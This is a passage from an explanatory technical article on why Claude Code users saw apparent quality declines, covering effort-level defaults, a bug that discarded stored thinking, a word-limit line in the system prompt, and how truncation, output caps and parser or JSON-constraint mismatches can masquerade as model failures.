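A user who complained in the last days of March may have had a model that thought less, one that no longer had access to its earlier thinking, or both. All three changes were in Anthropic's products. Developers who called the same models directly were unaffected, so a change in the models themselves can't explain these problems.

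Even the date of a complaint isn't enough to determine which default the user had. The changelog lists the lower default only for Opus 4.6 on two subscription plans, while Anthropic's later account also includes Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's digest for week 17, starting 20 April, lists the return to high effort for Pro and Max subscribers, nearly two weeks after the date in that account. Perhaps the reversal reached subscribers on different plans at different times.

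### Lost thinking and a limit on words

The bug came from a change meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's thinking in the conversation, so that the reasons for an edit or tool call are available on later turns. If a session was idle for over an hour, the stored text expired and the service had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided to remove the old thinking once, at that point, so that there would be less text to process.

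The program instead removed older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost its reasoning for the current task as well. Each deletion also altered the text the service had stored. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

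Effort settings couldn't have fixed this problem, because a model at max effort might think at length on each turn and still lose most of that thinking on the next one. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle and was hard to reproduce, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change was a format rule. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, unless the task needed more detail, final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

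This is better evidence than the complaints because Anthropic could compare the same model with and without the line. It is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that format requests can lower accuracy. But Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and it says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The result also comes from the evaluation that showed a problem, so it may overstate the typical loss.

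### Evidence from users' transcripts

Some users tried to measure the decline. One analysed stored Claude Code transcripts and concluded that the depth of the model's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. In reply, bcherny pointed out that Claude Code had begun to hide thinking from its interface. Transcripts stored on a user's computer then lack the raw thinking, even though the model still produces it, so someone analysing those files could wrongly conclude that the model was thinking less.

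Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced thinking. Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February and, according to the comment, medium effort became the default on 3 March. The second change came too late to explain a fall by late February. Adaptive thinking and the hidden text remain possible causes, and we can't distinguish their effects from the transcripts alone.

Anthropic supplies a count of thinking tokens with each reply, even when it hides the thinking text. In its example, 312 of a reply's 348 output tokens are thinking tokens. A count of zero would be good evidence that the model hadn't thought, unlike a blank in a transcript, where the text may have been hidden.

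In another comment, Anthropic's bcherny reported on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a payment service's API version and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to some turns, and offered a temporary workaround, a setting that restored a fixed reasoning budget.

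The explanation is plausible, because a model that skips its trace has less opportunity to notice that it should look something up. But the user sent in these sessions because they went wrong, and Cherny's comment doesn't give the number of turns on which the model skipped thinking and was still right. Without that number, we can't tell how much the missing trace raised the risk of an error. Rerunning each failed turn several times with a fixed budget would be a better test.

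That test would work only on some models. According to Anthropic, users can restore a fixed budget on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the setting has no effect on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 or later versions.

### Finding out which setting was in force

A user's belief about the effort level is also weak evidence, because Claude Code can take the level from five places. In order of priority, they are an environment variable, a choice made during the session, an option given at launch, a saved setting and the model's default. A forgotten environment variable therefore overrides the level a user picks during the session.

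The program may also run the model at a different level from the one requested. Opus 4.6 has no xhigh setting, for example, so a request for xhigh runs at high. If a user changes the level while the model is working, the model can continue at the old level until the next message, although the session header shows the new one. An earlier version of the program reported "currently high" in its status message even when it was sending no level.

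Telling Claude Code to send no level would apparently move Sonnet 5.5 from medium to high. Claude Code's default for Sonnet 5.5 is medium, but for direct calls by developers, Anthropic names only Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as defaulting to medium and gives high as the default for most other models.

A single task can run at several effort levels. Claude Code can hand parts of a job to helper agents, and in November Anthropic changed how those agents get their effort level. A helper running on a different model from the main conversation used to inherit the session's level, but now uses the level saved for its own model or that model's default. A user who ran a job at max effort both before and after the change may have received different amounts of reasoning on the delegated parts.

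### Replies that run out of room

Because the trace counts toward the output cap, it can leave too little room for the answer. If a trace takes $t$ tokens and the answer needs $a$, the reply is complete only when

$$t + a \le M,$$

where $M$ is the cap on total output. Anthropic's example reply has $t = 312$ and $a = 36$. A cap of 340 tokens would cut off the end of the answer, and a cap of 300 would leave no answer at all, although the same answer without thinking would fit eight times over.

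On Claude, a reply that hits the token cap carries the stop reason "max_tokens", so a developer who sees broken JSON can check whether the model made a mistake or was cut off. Anthropic suggests raising the cap if the requests needed the reasoning and lowering the effort level if they didn't. It warns that truncation is more likely at high effort and above. A comparison of JSON validity across effort levels should report how many replies hit the cap, because truncated replies could otherwise be mistaken for failures to follow instructions.

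Fixed budgets had a similar problem, because the budget only had to be one token smaller than the output cap. Decode Claude recommends a thinking budget of 63,999 tokens for models with a cap of 64,000, as a way to double the default. A model that used the whole budget would have one token left for the answer. Models seldom think for that long, so the setting might work for months before failing on a very hard problem.

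### Parsers and JSON constraints

When developers run open models in a serving program such as vLLM, the parser that separates the trace from the answer can also fail if it doesn't match the model's markers. For example, gpt-oss uses channel names instead of thinking markers, so a parser that looks for thinking markers may return the entire output as the answer.

The parser also needs a rule for traces that never end. If it treats all text as thinking until a closing marker appears, a reply without that marker will have an empty answer. If it requires both markers before it removes anything, the user will see the whole unfinished trace. The choice can also affect measured accuracy. The chemistry model of Aneesh and colleagues lost almost eight points when only text after the closing marker counted.

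JSON constraints can also cause a problem if they apply too early. Software that guarantees valid JSON blocks any token that would break the format. If it does this from the first token of the reply, the model can't write the marker that opens a trace, because a JSON object has to begin with a brace. A developer who requested both thinking and valid JSON then gets only the JSON, perhaps with some reasoning in its text fields, and accuracy may fall to roughly the level without thinking.

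The software can avoid this by applying the constraint only after the thinking trace closes, but this can fail when thinking is off. In that mode, a template like Qwen3's puts an empty thinking block, including the closing marker, into the prompt. If the software looks for the marker only in the model's output, it never finds it and never applies the constraint. The thinking switch then appears to cause invalid JSON, when the actual cause is a mismatch between the template and the serving software.

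The raw output usually shows whether the parser or the model failed. If a closing marker separates the reasoning from the answer and the user still sees both, the parser is at fault. If the reasoning comes after the closing marker, or the template had already closed the trace, the model has written the reasoning as part of its answer, which is the kind of mode leakage Lei and colleagues measured. A developer can fix the parser by changing a setting, but a model that reasons in its answers may need a different prompt or further training. Users of closed services seldom see the raw output, so their bug reports often can't distinguish parser faults from mode leakage.
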